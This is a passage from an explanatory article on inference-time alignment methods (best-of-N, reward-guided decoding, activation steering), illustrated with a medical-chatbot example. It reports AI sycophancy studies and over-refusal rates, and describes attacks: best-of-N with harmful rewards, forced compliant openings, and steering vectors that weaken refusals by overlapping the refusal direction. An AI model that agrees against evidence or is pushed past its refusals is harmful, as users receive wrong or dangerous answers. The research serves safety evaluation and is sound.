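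A chain like QAlign's can do somewhat better than independent draws because it can keep a promising opening and resample only the rest, but the base model still has to write every piece. This limit also applies to bad answers, though it doesn't fully protect against them. Beirami and colleagues mention that attackers use best-of-N with a reward that favors harmful output to extract answers that a model rarely produces.

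Repeated training can exceed the limit. A developer could sample four answers per prompt, fine-tune the model to imitate the best one, and then repeat the process with the new model. If each round reproduced the best-of-4 distribution perfectly, two rounds would equal best-of-16 from the original model and three would equal best-of-64. The probability of answer C would rise from 5% to 19% after one round, 56% after two and 96% after three. Ten rounds would equal roughly best-of-1,000,000 and would take 40 draws per prompt during training, but only one draw per prompt afterward. According to Beirami and colleagues, Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 on best-of-N outputs, and PPO and GRPO also sample from the current weights at every step.

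The Apple results show how far real training algorithms fall short of this ideal, and a KL penalty deliberately discourages the model from moving far from the original base model. Repetition also compounds the reward model's errors at the same speed, so after ten perfect rounds the model would give answer D almost every time. But the arithmetic omits a further advantage of training. All prompts share the same weights, so a habit rewarded on one question can spread to others where the model never sampled it.

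Whether best-of-n is enough for a medical chatbot depends in practice on how often the base model already does what its developers want. If the model asks about warning signs in one answer out of a thousand, best-of-16 will have such an answer to choose less than 2% of the time. The rest of the time, no reward model can select one, so the developers have to change the distribution of answers by fine-tuning the model, changing the prompt or intervening while the model is writing.

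## How can a reward guide a model token by token?

Reward-guided decoding applies the reward during generation, by raising the probability of next tokens that are likely to lead to good answers. In principle, this reproduces the tilted distribution exactly while generating only one answer per prompt. It is hard in practice because the reward is defined for finished answers, so the decoder needs a way to predict the final reward from an unfinished one.

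### The exact rule for the next token

Let s stand for the prompt and the tokens so far, and v for a candidate next token. The probability of v after s is the total probability of all answers that begin with s and v, divided by the total for all answers that begin with s. Under the tilted distribution, each answer contributes π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x). Z(x) appears above and below the line and cancels, and so does the base model's probability of s. What remains is

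p(v|s) = π_ref(v|s) · W(s,v) / W(s)

where W is the average of exp(r(x,y)/β) over the complete answers that the base model would write from that point. W(s) is the same for every candidate, so it only makes the probabilities sum to one. The rule is therefore to multiply each token's base probability by the expected exponentiated reward over all its continuations.

Suppose the chatbot from the headache example can begin with one of three tokens. "Most" always leads to answer A, the list of common causes, and "While" always leads to B, which adds the warning signs. "Have" begins a question and leads to C, the best answer, half the time and to A the other half. As before, A, B and C have overall base probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

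| First token | Base probability | Average of exp(reward), β = 1 | Product | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Most" | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| "While" | 0.25 | 2.72 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| "Have" | 0.10 | 4.19 | 0.42 | 0.24 |

The products sum to 1.75, the same Z as before. After "Have", the same rule gives answer C a probability of 0.88. Multiplying this by 0.24, the probability of "Have", gives 0.21, which is C's share of the tilted distribution.

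*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) gives the logarithmic form of this average, β log W, which is the value of a prefix. This value is the expected reward minus the KL penalty when the best policy continues from that prefix. The paper also notes that the average is over the base model's own answers, so we can estimate it by sampling from that model.

Estimating W from trial continuations is practical once per prompt but not once per token. With ten candidate tokens and 16 continuations each, a 128-token answer would need more than 20,000 continuations. Small samples also miss rare successes. Suppose a token leads to a reward of 3 once in 100 continuations and to 0 otherwise. At β = 0.5, the true average of exp(reward/β) is about 5, but 85% of 16-continuation samples contain no success and give an estimate of 1. In *GenARM*, Xu, Sehwag and colleagues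 (2024) timed Transfer-Q, which cuts each trial continuation to 20 tokens. It still took 131 seconds to write 128 tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model. Practical methods therefore replace W with something that takes less computation.

### Scoring a prefix with a full-answer reward model

The cheapest substitute is the reward model that a developer already has. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, take the ten most probable next tokens, append each one to the text so far, and ask the reward model to score the unfinished result. They then choose the token with the highest value of

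log π_ref(v|s) + w · r(s,v)

where the weight w does the job of 1/β.

However, the reward model learned only from comparisons between whole answers. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that such a model can fit its training data perfectly and still give a prefix any score, because the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't include scores for prefixes. For example, it could score every prefix 0. In the headache example, "Most", "While" and "Have" would then keep their base probabilities, and the reward would have no effect until the last token, which is too late to make the model ask a question.

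In practice, a reward model trained on whole answers generalises to partial ones, so its prefix scores usually carry some information, but they can still be poor. *TreeBoN* (2024) reports that, for answers longer than 128 tokens, the score after a third of the answer correlated only weakly with the final score.

Results for ARGS vary accordingly. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies, Khanov and colleagues raised the average reward by about 20% over greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, but they used the same reward model to guide the replies and to score them. With GPT-4 as judge, ARGS won or tied 64% of comparisons with greedy decoding but only 54% of those with ordinary top-k sampling. Xu and colleagues later found that a DPO-trained model beat ARGS in 71% of comparisons, and that ARGS often produced gibberish in longer answers.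 ARGS works better with a better reward model. In tests by Lin and Zhang, it raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, from 44.1% to 51.4%, but lowered the score of a 3-billion-parameter model with a weaker reward model from 39.5% to 37.3%.

### Training a scorer for unfinished answers

Rashid and colleagues fix the mismatch by training on prefixes. In their method, PARGS, they cut the preferred and rejected answers to the same length and assume that the prefix of the preferred answer is also the better one. With enough data, the difference between two prefix scores reflects how likely one is to lead to the preferred answer. The resulting decoder still does not sample from the optimal RLHF policy, because each token's probability is proportional to a ratio of two different optimal policies, one for prefixes of the current length and one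 for prefixes a token shorter.

PARGS beat ARGS in most comparisons when summarising Reddit posts. On dialogue, with Llama-2-7B and a reward model about 20 times smaller, PARGS was only slightly better than ARGS. Its average reward was −0.88, lower than DPO's −0.79 and best-of-10's 0.17. GPT-4 preferred PARGS to DPO only 27% of the time, with 14% ties.

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) instead learns a value function, called a "prefix scorer", that predicts the average reward if the base model continues from a given point. One version samples complete answers and uses each answer's final reward as the target for all its prefixes. Another, CD-Q, trains the scorer so that a prefix's value equals the average value of its possible next tokens, weighted by their base probabilities. During generation, the method multiplies each token's base probability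 by the exponential of its predicted value.

The average reward differs from the average exponentiated reward. "While" and "Have" both lead to a mean reward of 1, so controlled decoding raises their probabilities by the same factor, whereas the exact rule favours "Have" because it sometimes leads to the best answer. At β = 0.5, "Have" gets a probability of 0.53 under the exact rule and 0.23 under the mean-reward rule. Mudgal and colleagues prove that their rule is optimal for an objective that optimises only the next token and leaves the rest to the base model, which they acknowledge is more restrictive than the RLHF objective. *Q♯* (2025) argues that using the mean in the full problem can lower the reward and increase the KL divergence, and learns the exact value instead. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) scores a prefix by its best possible continuation. The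 exact value lies between the mean and the maximum, approaching the mean as β grows and the maximum as β shrinks.

In experiments by Mudgal and colleagues, noise in the scorer mattered at least as much as the choice of formula. Steering a small Google model token by token brought little improvement in helpfulness and harmlessness. Steering it in blocks worked much better. In this method, the model generates K continuations of at most 32 tokens, keeps the one with the highest prefix score, and continues from there. Blockwise steering still did not match best-of-N on the same task. The prefix scorers matched human preferences on 63% of test pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model used to train them. When the reward was the length of the answer, which is easy to predict, CD-Q with six continuations per block did as well as best-of-50.

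Small errors also compound. If a scorer inflates one token's weight by 1% at each of 128 steps, the whole answer gets 3.6 times the weight it should have. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proposes having the decoder occasionally erase and rewrite tokens, and proves that this backtracking keeps the errors from compounding under certain assumptions about the scorer's errors.

### Reward models that score every token

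GenARM builds the reward model so that it produces token scores directly. Xu and colleagues give it the form of a language model, π_r, and define the reward of an answer as the sum of its token log-probabilities:

r(x,y) = log π_r(y₁|x) + log π_r(y₂|x, y₁) + … + log π_r(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

They train it on ordinary preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, so that preferred answers get higher totals. To choose a token, the decoder multiplies the two models' probabilities:

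π(v|s) ∝ π_ref(v|s) · π_r(v|s)^(1/β)

This takes one pass through each model per token, regardless of vocabulary size. Xu and colleagues also prove that the form loses no generality, because for every reward function there is a π_r that ranks answers identically and leads to the same RLHF optimum.

That theorem applies to complete answers. It doesn't hold for the token rule, which rescales the probabilities to sum to one at every step and leaves out the average over continuations that the exact rule requires. The table shows what each approach would do in the headache example at β = 1 if its scorer had learned its own target perfectly.

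| First token | Base | Exact | Mean reward | Best continuation | GenARM's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Most" | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "While" | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| "Have" | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

GenARM's rule gives "Have" too high a probability because two texts begin with that token, and π_r counts both in full, no matter how unlikely the base model is to write them. In this example the error favours the better answer. In general it favours tokens that begin many well-rated texts, whether or not the base model would write them.

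GenARM nevertheless worked better than its predecessors. On 300 HH-RLHF prompts, with GPT-4 as judge, it won 65% of comparisons with ARGS and lost 26%. It won 48% against DPO and lost 45%, which is a tie on 300 prompts. It generated 128 tokens in 7.3 seconds, about 18 times faster than Transfer-Q. But the guide in this test was the same 7-billion-parameter model that DPO started from, fine-tuned on the same data, also for a single pass. GenARM therefore saved no training, and it had to run two models instead of one.

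A small guide can steer a large model, which avoids the need to train the large model. Xu and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter guide with a 70-billion-parameter model from the Tulu 2 family and recovered more than 70% of the improvement from training the large model with DPO. An operator can also combine several guides, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and change their exponents between questions. *UniARM* (2026) describes this arrangement and a successor, PARM, which combines the different preferences in one guide.

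### Adding the difference between two small models

Emulated fine-tuning takes its guidance from a small model's versions before and after preference tuning. The decoder computes

log π_large(v|s) + log π_tuned(v|s) − log π_untuned(v|s)

for each token and converts the results back into probabilities. Researchers call this logit arithmetic, after the logits, the raw token scores that a model turns into probabilities.

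Suppose the large model gives "Most", "While" and "Have" probabilities of 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10. The small model gives them 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 before tuning, and 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 after. Tuning has multiplied its three probabilities by 0.57, 1.5 and 3. Applying the same factors to the large model and rescaling gives 0.36, 0.36 and 0.29.

If tuning has reached the RLHF optimum, the ratio of tuned to untuned probabilities equals the small model's factor W(s,v)/W(s). The rule gives back the tuned model when applied to the small model, but it is an approximation for a larger model, which would continue from each token differently.

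Subtracting the untuned model also removes the small model's general tendencies, so that only the effect of tuning carries over. GenARM does not subtract an untuned model. If its guide were the small untuned model, which has had no training on preferences, the product rule at β = 1 would still raise the probability of "Most" from 0.65 to 0.88, because both models already give it a high probability. Some of GenARM's effect may therefore come from making common tokens more common. Both techniques need models that divide text into the same tokens.

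### LLMdoctor

The strongest results for this family come from *LLMdoctor* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026), in which a smaller "doctor" model guides a large, frozen "patient" model. The names are metaphors, and the method has nothing to do with medicine. Shen and colleagues object that GenARM learns from one preference per answer and has to spread it over every token, so words like "and" or "the" can get credit merely because they appear in good answers.

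The method identifies which tokens matter by giving the patient model two instructions, one to be helpful, accurate and polite and one to be less helpful and omit critical information. For each token in a human-rated answer, it measures the gap between the log-probabilities under the two instructions. A token with a probability of 0.20 under the good instruction and 0.05 under the bad one has a gap of log 4, or about 1.39. The method divides each gap by the average gap for that answer, converts the result to a score between 0 and 1, and sets low scores to zero. The remaining tokens get a positive reward if people preferred the answer and a negative one if they rejected it.

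This procedure uses the size of the gap but ignores its direction. If a preferred answer contains a careless phrase that the unhelpful version of the model would be more likely to write, that phrase still gets a positive reward.

The doctor model then learns from these token rewards by a technique borrowed from generative flow networks, which are models that learn to produce outputs in proportion to their reward. Each prefix has a "flow", the product of a score built from its token rewards and a value that the doctor model learns to estimate. The probability of getting from one prefix to a longer one should equal the ratio of their flows:

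log F(longer prefix) − log F(shorter prefix) = sum of the doctor's log-probabilities for the tokens in between

Training penalises the squared difference between the two sides for every pair of prefixes in an answer. A 128-token answer gives 8,256 such pairs, while an ordinary preference label gives one comparison. An extra loss makes the learned value higher after a better next token than after a worse one. Because the target is a distribution rather than a single best answer, the doctor model should keep more variety in its output. During generation, the decoder multiplies the two models' probabilities, much as GenARM does, with an adjustable exponent on each.

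Shen and colleagues compared LLMdoctor with other methods on 300 HH-RLHF prompts, using GPT-4o as judge.

| LLMdoctor against | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 57.8% | 6.4% | 35.8% |
| GenARM | 58.5% | 7.2% | 34.3% |
| CARDS (selects short segments) | 69.5% | 5.9% | 24.6% |
| ARGS | 73.2% | 5.6% | 21.2% |
| Transfer-Q | 74.1% | 4.5% | 21.4% |

LLMdoctor scored 61% against DPO, counting each tie as half a win. With 300 prompts, the margin of error is about 5 or 6 points, so the lead is probably real for this model and this judge. Most of the lead seems to come from the flow training, since the score fell to 53% without the loss over pairs of prefixes. That is close to the 52% that GenARM scored against DPO in the same study.

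However, the test model, LLaMA-7B, came out in early 2023, and the version used here had only had supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers. Current models have had far more preference training and reinforcement learning, so a guide may have less to improve. The doctor is itself a fine-tuned model, so the result shows that training a guide can beat training the model directly with DPO, but gives little evidence about doing without training. With Tulu 2, also from 2023, a 7-billion-parameter doctor brought the 70-billion-parameter model to a win rate of 82.5% against a common reference, effectively tying with DPO's 82.0% without any training of the large model.

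Shen and colleagues also argue that earlier methods cap a large model's performance, because under strong guidance its output comes to match that of its small guide. Their proof covers the limit in which the guide's weight becomes infinite, and it applies equally to the product rule that LLMdoctor uses. At moderate weights, the large model still influences the output.

### Using gradients to go beyond the model's own candidates

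All of these methods struggle to make a token common if the base model almost never chooses it, and ARGS considers only the base model's ten most likely tokens. A reward model contains information about the other tokens because it is differentiable with respect to its input. One backward pass through it estimates how the score would change if any other token in the vocabulary replaced the current one.

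SEA, an early attempt to use these gradients, adjusts the logits of a whole draft at once. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) reported large safety gains over best-of-64 in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*. But the adjusted logits do not always correspond to fluent text. In Lin and Zhang's tests, SEA lowered the helpfulness score of an instruction-tuned Llama model from 8.03 to 7.34 out of 10.

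Lin and Zhang's own method, Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization (GGRO), changes far fewer tokens:

1. The base model writes normally while the decoder tracks the entropy of its next-token probabilities, a measure of how uncertain the model is.
2. Where entropy exceeds a threshold, the decoder inserts the token that the reward gradient favours most, called a nudging token.
3. The base model continues from that token to the next uncertain position.
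4. The decoder repeats this a few times with new nudging tokens and keeps the segment with the highest reward.

At the recommended threshold of 1.5, nudging tokens make up about 10% of the text. The table gives the main results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In the safety test, an attacker forces the model to begin its reply to a harmful request as if complying.

| Test | Unsteered model | Best-of-64 | GGRO |
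|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks (lower is better) | 54.0% | 34.3% | 26.2% |
| Harmless questions refused (lower is better) | 6.0% | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| Helpfulness on HH-RLHF, scored by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.03 | 8.67 | 8.75 |
| MMLU-Pro accuracy | 44.1% | 52.5% | 54.0% |

The safety gain is substantial and depends on the gradient. When Lin and Zhang replaced the nudging tokens with ordinary samples from the base model, the attack success rate rose from 26% to 38%, while MMLU-Pro accuracy fell by only about one point. These results fit the idea of coverage. Once an attacker has made the model start complying, a refusal is unlikely, but a token from outside the usual candidates can lead back to one. On ordinary questions, the base model already offers good candidates, so there is less to gain. With a 3-billion-parameter model and a weaker reward model, GGRO performed about as well as the best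 alternatives on every test.

Lin and Zhang also show that GGRO's segments score higher than ordinary samples, but the scores come from the same reward model that supplied the gradients, so this is weak evidence of better coverage. More convincingly, GGRO's accuracy on MMLU-Pro kept rising as they increased refinements to eight, while best-of-N's accuracy peaked and then fell. They compared GGRO only with other test-time methods, so whether it outperforms further safety training is unknown.

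GGRO also depends on the base model being uncertain where it needs correcting. The three-token headache example has an entropy of 0.86, well below the threshold, so GGRO would not intervene, and the model would still open with "Most" 65% of the time. GGRO would also fail to correct a chatbot that confidently reassures someone who has a dangerous symptom.

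## Can a model be aligned by changing its internal activations?

Activation steering changes a model's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes its output probabilities. Unlike reward-guided decoding, which changes the probabilities themselves, it needs no reward model. The developer usually adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations while the model answers. This can change behaviour substantially, even where the model was confident. But in the broadest comparisons so far, no steering method has clearly beaten a good prompt once side effects are taken into account, and steering can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

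### Building and adding a steering vector

A language model processes text in layers, typically a few dozen. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, often a few thousand long. Each layer reads these numbers and adds to their values. Researchers usually add a steering vector to the residual stream at one layer, in the middle or later part of the model.

The most common recipe is contrastive activation addition. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, use it with multiple-choice questions about a trait such as sycophancy. They run the model twice on each question, once with the answer letter that shows the trait and once with the letter that shows its opposite. The rest of the text is identical. If h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations at the answer letter in the two runs, the steering vector is

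v = average of (h⁺ − h⁻)

Averaging over many questions should cancel what each question was about and leave the trait. When the model is in use, the developer replaces the activation h at the chosen layer with

h + m·v

where m sets the strength, and a negative m pushes away from the trait. To pick the layer, Li and colleagues tried them all on harmless prompts and looked for strong effects. They chose layer 14 of 32 in a Llama 2 model and layer 30 of 48 in a larger Qwen model.

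Suppose activations have only two numbers, and the developer wants the headache chatbot to open by asking about warning signs. Two pairs of example answers give:

| | Opens with a question | Does not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (1.4, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.5) | (1.2, −0.4) |
| Pair 2 | (0.9, 0.3) | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Average | (1.15, 0.2) | (0.15, 0.7) | (1.0, −0.5) |

The steering vector is (1.0, −0.5). If the current activation is (0.3, 0.8), steering with m = 1 moves it to (1.3, 0.3).

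The effect on the next token is easiest to see at the last layer, where each token's score is a weighted sum of the activations (leaving out a normalisation step). If the weights for "Have" are (1.2, 0.4), each unit of m adds 1.2 − 0.2 = 1 to its score. Adding m to the score multiplies the token's probability by exp(m), before all the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. If the vector doesn't change the scores of "Most" and "While", the probability of "Have" rises from 0.10 to 0.23 at m = 1 and 0.45 at m = 2, and falls to 0.04 at m = −1.

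This has the same form as the tilted distribution, with m in place of 1/β. But the implied reward is assigned to each token, not to the answers it leads to, and no one has checked that it matches what patients want. The formula does not hold when the vector is added at earlier layers, because later layers transform it in complicated ways. Steering therefore has no known optimum, and developers find m by trial and error.

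How well a steering vector works also depends on which activations it is built from. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) varied only these activations, keeping the intervention fixed across three models and four kinds of task, and success rates changed substantially. The best vectors came from points where the model was about to produce the target behaviour, and it was not enough for the behaviour to appear somewhere in the text.

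### Steering selected attention heads

Inference-time intervention, which other researchers first developed to make answers more truthful, acts on a smaller target. Each layer contains several attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. The developer trains a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on each head's activations, keeps the heads whose probes best detect the behaviour, and steers only those. The push is

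h + α·s·w/‖w‖

where w is the direction the probe learned, s is the typical spread of activations along it, and α is the strength.

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) applied this to sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user against the evidence. The model answered a factual question, the user expressed doubt, and the model answered again. The table shows how often an initially correct answer became wrong.

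| What the researchers changed | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| System prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Attention heads, probe direction | 34.4% | 25.0% |

The Llama result is substantial, though a random push produced about a third of the effect. The Gemma result is weak. The percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, on which steering would have reduced Gemma's reversals from 35 among 86 correct first answers to 31 among 90. The system prompt also raised Gemma's accuracy on first answers from 52% to 63%, while steering raised it only to 55%.

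Probes on Gemma's residual stream detected sycophancy with up to 99.6% accuracy, but steering there had no effect, so a direction that can be used to detect a behaviour can't necessarily be used to control it.

### Steering only when it is needed

A fixed vector affects every answer, so in the example above it would also make the chatbot more likely to ask about warning signs when someone has only written to say thanks. Conditional steering adds a detector, for instance a second direction c, and applies the vector only when h·c exceeds a threshold. Researchers have also tried conditional steering on medical models. The detector limits side effects, but if it misses an emergency, the patient gets an answer from the unsteered model.

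Other methods vary the strength continuously. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule from earlier work that measures how far the activation already points in the desired direction and adds only what is missing. If the target is 1.5, the rule adds 1.1 when the current value is 0.4 and nothing when the activation has already reached 1.5.

*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) introduces Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), a method that learns to imitate a prompt's effect on a model's activations. The paper found that an instruction in a prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas a fixed vector is applied with the same strength at every token. PSR therefore estimates a separate strength for each token from its activations. It outperformed earlier steering methods on three benchmarks.

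### How steering compares with prompting and fine-tuning

The main benchmark, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), tests how well different methods can make two Gemma 2 models work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers to ordinary instructions. It covers 500 concepts, and most methods used 144 training examples per concept. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that got 0 on any of them got 0 overall.

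Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning. The only steering method competitive with them was ReFT-r1, which the team designed and which learns its vector by gradient descent. The difference in means was among the best methods for detecting a concept but not for steering. Genadi and colleagues found the same gap between detecting and steering. Sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into many separate features, did even worse. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes this result, arguing that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

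Later benchmarks have mostly confirmed that prompting outperforms steering. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), steering matched or beat prompting when the target was broad, but fell well behind as the requested behaviour became more specific. A steering vector may therefore be better suited to "be more cautious" than to "ask about a stiff neck before suggesting a painkiller". The best recent result for steering comes from Heyman and Vandeputte, who report that PSR compares favourably with prompting on *AxBench*.

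But the *AxBench* score counts few side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on 15 measures, including knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and resistance to attack. Any steering method that expressed the target more strongly than prompting also did more damage overall. On the larger Gemma model, one version of PSR raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2, with an average normalised loss of 0.12 on the other measures. Side effects generally grew with steering strength. For prompts in languages other than English, the intended effect often survived, but relevance and fluency fell further.

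These benchmarks measure control over topics and styles in models from 2024, so they provide little direct evidence on whether steering makes medical advice safer. They do set prompting as the baseline, since anyone who can steer a model can also write it a system prompt. A steering method that does not beat the prompt offers little except finer control over the strength of the effect.

### Does steering reduce sycophancy?

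Sycophancy is a natural target for steering because fine-tuning can cause it, as human raters often prefer answers that agree with them. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues, 2026) tested five models of about 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in which a fictitious expert endorsed a wrong answer. Its method finds the five tokens that most influenced the model's choice, blanks them out, and builds a steering vector from the resulting change in activations. Steering reduced agreement with the expert in all 30 combinations of model and prompt layout, in the best case from 96.1% to 25.1%.

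Each question had four options, and the expert endorsed each of the three wrong ones in turn. That lowest figure is suspicious because a model that answered "B" to every question would also agree with the expert about 25% of the time. The best results cluster near 25%, and three combinations, across two models, gave exactly 24.3%. Nguyen and colleagues interpret the clustering as a shared internal state with little deference to authority, but the same clustering would appear if strong steering had stopped the models from processing the question.

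The tuning makes this more plausible, because the team chose the layer and strength that gave the lowest sycophancy rate on a subset of the test items, without penalizing settings that produced other kinds of wrong answers. The formula also adds the direction associated with the influential tokens, although one would expect it to subtract it. The sycophancy rate alone cannot settle the question, because it falls whenever the model stops agreeing, whatever the reason.

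In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) designed a test that can detect this difference. The user asserts one side of a topic in one conversation and the other side in a separate one, such as "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is round". Buchan steered Llama 3 8B with the mean difference between its activations when it disagreed and when it agreed.

| Kind of statement | Agreement before steering | Relative reduction |
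|---|---|---|
| Topics on which the model agreed with both sides | 93% | 89% |
| Correct statements of established fact | 96% | 14% |

Steering reduced sycophantic agreement much more than agreement with true statements, so it did more than make the model say no to everything. But the model still became less likely to confirm true statements, especially under a neutral prompt, where it was hardly sycophantic to begin with. Under that prompt, weaker steering cut agreement with correct facts from 100% to 70%. For a patient who asks whether a sudden, severe headache needs urgent care, a chatbot made less likely to say yes could be more dangerous than a sycophantic one.

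The model's activations differed between the two kinds of agreement, but the steering vector overlapped almost equally with both. A better vector might separate them. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) reports that Kelkar and colleagues found that vectors for a doubtful or scrutinising persona achieved 68–98% of the reduction from targeted steering and preserved accuracy when the user was right.

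Aamir and Bin Adil looked for a sycophancy direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. After a user objected, both models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in more than 40% of cases. The researchers tested whether activations just before the second answer could predict these switches. They measured prediction by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen switch scores higher than a randomly chosen case where the model kept its answer. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

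In a pilot with 52 conversations, the usual mean-difference method scored 0.81 when tested on the same data used to find the direction. With more data and held-out questions, the best scores were 0.58 and 0.55, below the 0.70 set in advance as the minimum for a usable direction. The same procedure scored perfectly at detecting whether the user had objected at all, so it could find a direction where one existed.

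They did no steering, so the result does not prove that steering would fail in these models. It also conflicts less with the near-perfect probes of Genadi and colleagues than it seems to. Genadi and colleagues used models two to three times larger, and their labelled dialogues included the second answer, so the probes may partly have been detecting an apology the model had already written. A vector can look convincing on its own training examples and still contain almost no signal, which is easy to miss with a few dozen examples and thousands of dimensions.

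### Why unrelated steering can weaken refusals

Steering a model for an unrelated purpose can also affect its safety. Li and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich, audited six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests with harmless counterparts. They steered the models with nine vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness, none built to affect refusal. They sent the requests both unaltered and with two simple, well-known kinds of prompt attack.

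Steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points and lowered it by up to 50, depending on the trait and the model. Without an attack, the change was usually under 15 points. Steering towards sycophancy generally made attacks more successful, but steering towards coordination with other AI systems unexpectedly made them less successful.

Steering vectors affect safety largely because they overlap with a single direction in the activations that earlier research had found to strongly control whether a model refuses. Li and colleagues computed this direction as the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless requests, and measured each vector's overlap with it by the cosine of the angle between them. Under one of the two attacks, this overlap explained at least 85% of the variance in how the vectors affected safety in five of the six models. In the smallest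 model it explained only 2%, although the relationship there was strong under the other attack. These results rest on only nine vectors per model, but the pattern recurs across models.

In the two-number example, suppose the refusal direction is r = (0, 1) and the model refuses when the second number is above 1. A harmful request produces the activation (0.2, 1.6), so the model refuses. The vector for opening with a question was (1.0, −0.5), because the examples that opened with a question also happened to be lower on the second number. If the developer adds this vector at m = 1.5 to get more questions, the activation becomes (1.7, 0.85), and the model complies with the harmful request.

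The obvious repair is to remove the overlap before steering:

v′ = v − (v·r)·r

Here v′ is (1.0, 0), the steered activation is (1.7, 1.6), and the model refuses again. In the real models, this repair reduced the average change in attack success by only 11–25%. The overlap is a good warning sign, but the single direction accounts for only part of the harm. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions, or that later layers recreate the part that was removed.

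Ordinary capability tests would not have revealed the problem, because general knowledge scores mostly changed by less than 5 points. A vector that pointed along the refusal direction lowered the attack rate, but it also made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests. This would be a problem in a medical chatbot, whose users need answers to ordinary questions about medicine doses.

Xiong and colleagues found that vectors a developer might well deploy caused the same kind of damage. One vector, built using only harmless instructions, made models more compliant. In Llama 3 8B, it cut refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 0%, but raised the success rate of plainly worded harmful requests from 2% to 38.5%. Another encouraged answers in JSON, a structured data format. In Llama 2 7B, it raised the share of valid JSON answers from 61% to 74%, and the success rate of harmful requests from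 0% to 11.5%.

They attribute this to the first few tokens of the answer. Safety training mostly teaches a model to begin with a refusal, and the model then continues from whatever it has written. A vector that favours a helpful opening, or an opening bracket, makes the model less likely to start with a refusal. They measured the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered models at each token and found it largest at the beginning of the answer, especially for harmful requests. This fits Lin and Zhang's safety test, in which an attacker forced the opening words. It also fits the geometric account, since a shift along the refusal direction would show up first in the opening.

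Including harmful prompts in the data used to build the vector reduced the damage in a preliminary test. But ordinary steering still makes prompt attacks that adapt to the model's replies more effective. One such attack succeeded on 77% of harmful requests with the unsteered Llama 2 model and on 95% after compliance steering.

### What steering offers instead of fine-tuning

Making a steering vector takes little data and compute. *AxBench* used 72 positive and 72 negative examples per concept, and computing the difference in means requires only forward passes through the model and averaging. The vector is a list of a few thousand numbers, and an operator can strengthen, weaken or remove it between answers, which is harder to do with fine-tuned weights.

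Fine-tuning can also have hidden side effects. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier work by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened safety. *AxBench* suggests that fine-tuning usually gives better control than steering, but no one has yet shown that steering does more damage for the same gain in helpfulness.

Steering requires access to the model's activations. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that, under assumptions that fit most current models, almost surely no prompt can exactly reproduce the internal states that steering creates. They conclude that ordinary users may not be able to reach a weakness that someone exposes by steering. A prompt might still lead to the same answer, because the proof concerns only exact matches between internal states. The result also doesn't protect a model that its own developer has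 steered, because attackers then send their prompts to the steered version.

Results also transfer poorly between models. Buchan's method cut sycophantic agreement from 93% to about 9% in Llama 3 8B, but only from 96% to 85% in Mistral 7B. Xiong and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests whenever the vector, layer or strength changes. This offsets some of the convenience of steering, because a model with an adjustable m needs testing at every strength its operator might use, while a fine-tuned model has one set of weights to test.

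## Can prompts, examples and self-revision replace fine-tuning?

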